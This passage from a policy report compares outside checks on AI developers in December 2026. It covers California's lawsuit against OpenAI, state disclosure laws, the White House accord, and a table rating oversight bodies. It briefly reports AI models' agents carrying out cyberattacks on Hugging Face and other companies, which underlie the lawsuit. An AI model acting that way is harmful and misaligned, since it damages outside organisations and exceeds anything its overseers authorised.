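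The case shows the strengths and weaknesses of a public prosecutor as a check. OpenAI's leaders did not choose Bonta and cannot dismiss him, and a court order would bind them. But he did not open his investigation until about two months after the attack, and he sued two months after that. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta counts at least 80 incidents and says the company has not answered his detailed questions about them. He is also suing the OpenAI Foundation, which is meant to oversee the business.

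Other American laws had not taken full effect by December 2026. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it relies on disclosure and fines. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, which could reveal whether companies follow their frameworks. But if companies choose and pay those auditors, they will have the same power over them that Gujarat's factories had over their own auditors. A proposal from members of Congress would require independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

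The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September gives the government no power to stop anything. It commits companies to independent assessment but doesn't specify how much assessors must be allowed to see. OpenAI was therefore able to present its November agreements as support for the accord in its announcement, even though Transluce says the access it received falls short of what Altman promised. A company that left the accord would face criticism but no legal penalty.

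### How the arrangements compare

The European Commission comes closest to passing all four tests, though only for models that reach the European market. Inside the companies, OpenAI's committee has the most direct power over a release, and METR at Anthropic is probably the best informed. The table describes December 2026, so it leaves out the New York and Illinois requirements that had not yet taken effect. Several entries are judgement calls, especially those marked "partly".

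| Arrangement | Leaders do not appoint it | Can see the facts | Has power to act | Leaders cannot abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Partly: many directors also sit on the company's board | Partly: relies on management | Yes: can replace the company's directors | Partly: agreements with state officials protect it, but staff and investors defeated its predecessor |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partly: its chair serves only on the foundation's board | Partly: also receives Transluce's full findings | Yes: can halt a release | Mostly: the agreement with California protects it |
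| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly: founders helped choose the first trustees | Partly: no clear right to review each release | Indirectly: elects four of seven directors | Partly: changes need wide agreement |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Yes | Little beyond published information | No: the founders can outvote them | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Partly: narrow questions and limited contact with staff | No: can only publish | No: short agreements that OpenAI need not renew |
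| METR at Anthropic | No | Mostly: broad access with some exclusions | No: can only publish | No: depends on Anthropic's continued consent |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes, within the European market | Yes |
| California's attorney general and Senate Bill 53 | Yes | Partly: company reports and disputed subpoenas | Partly: fines and court orders, usually after the event | Yes |
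| White House accord | No | Depends on what each company allows | No | No: companies can leave |
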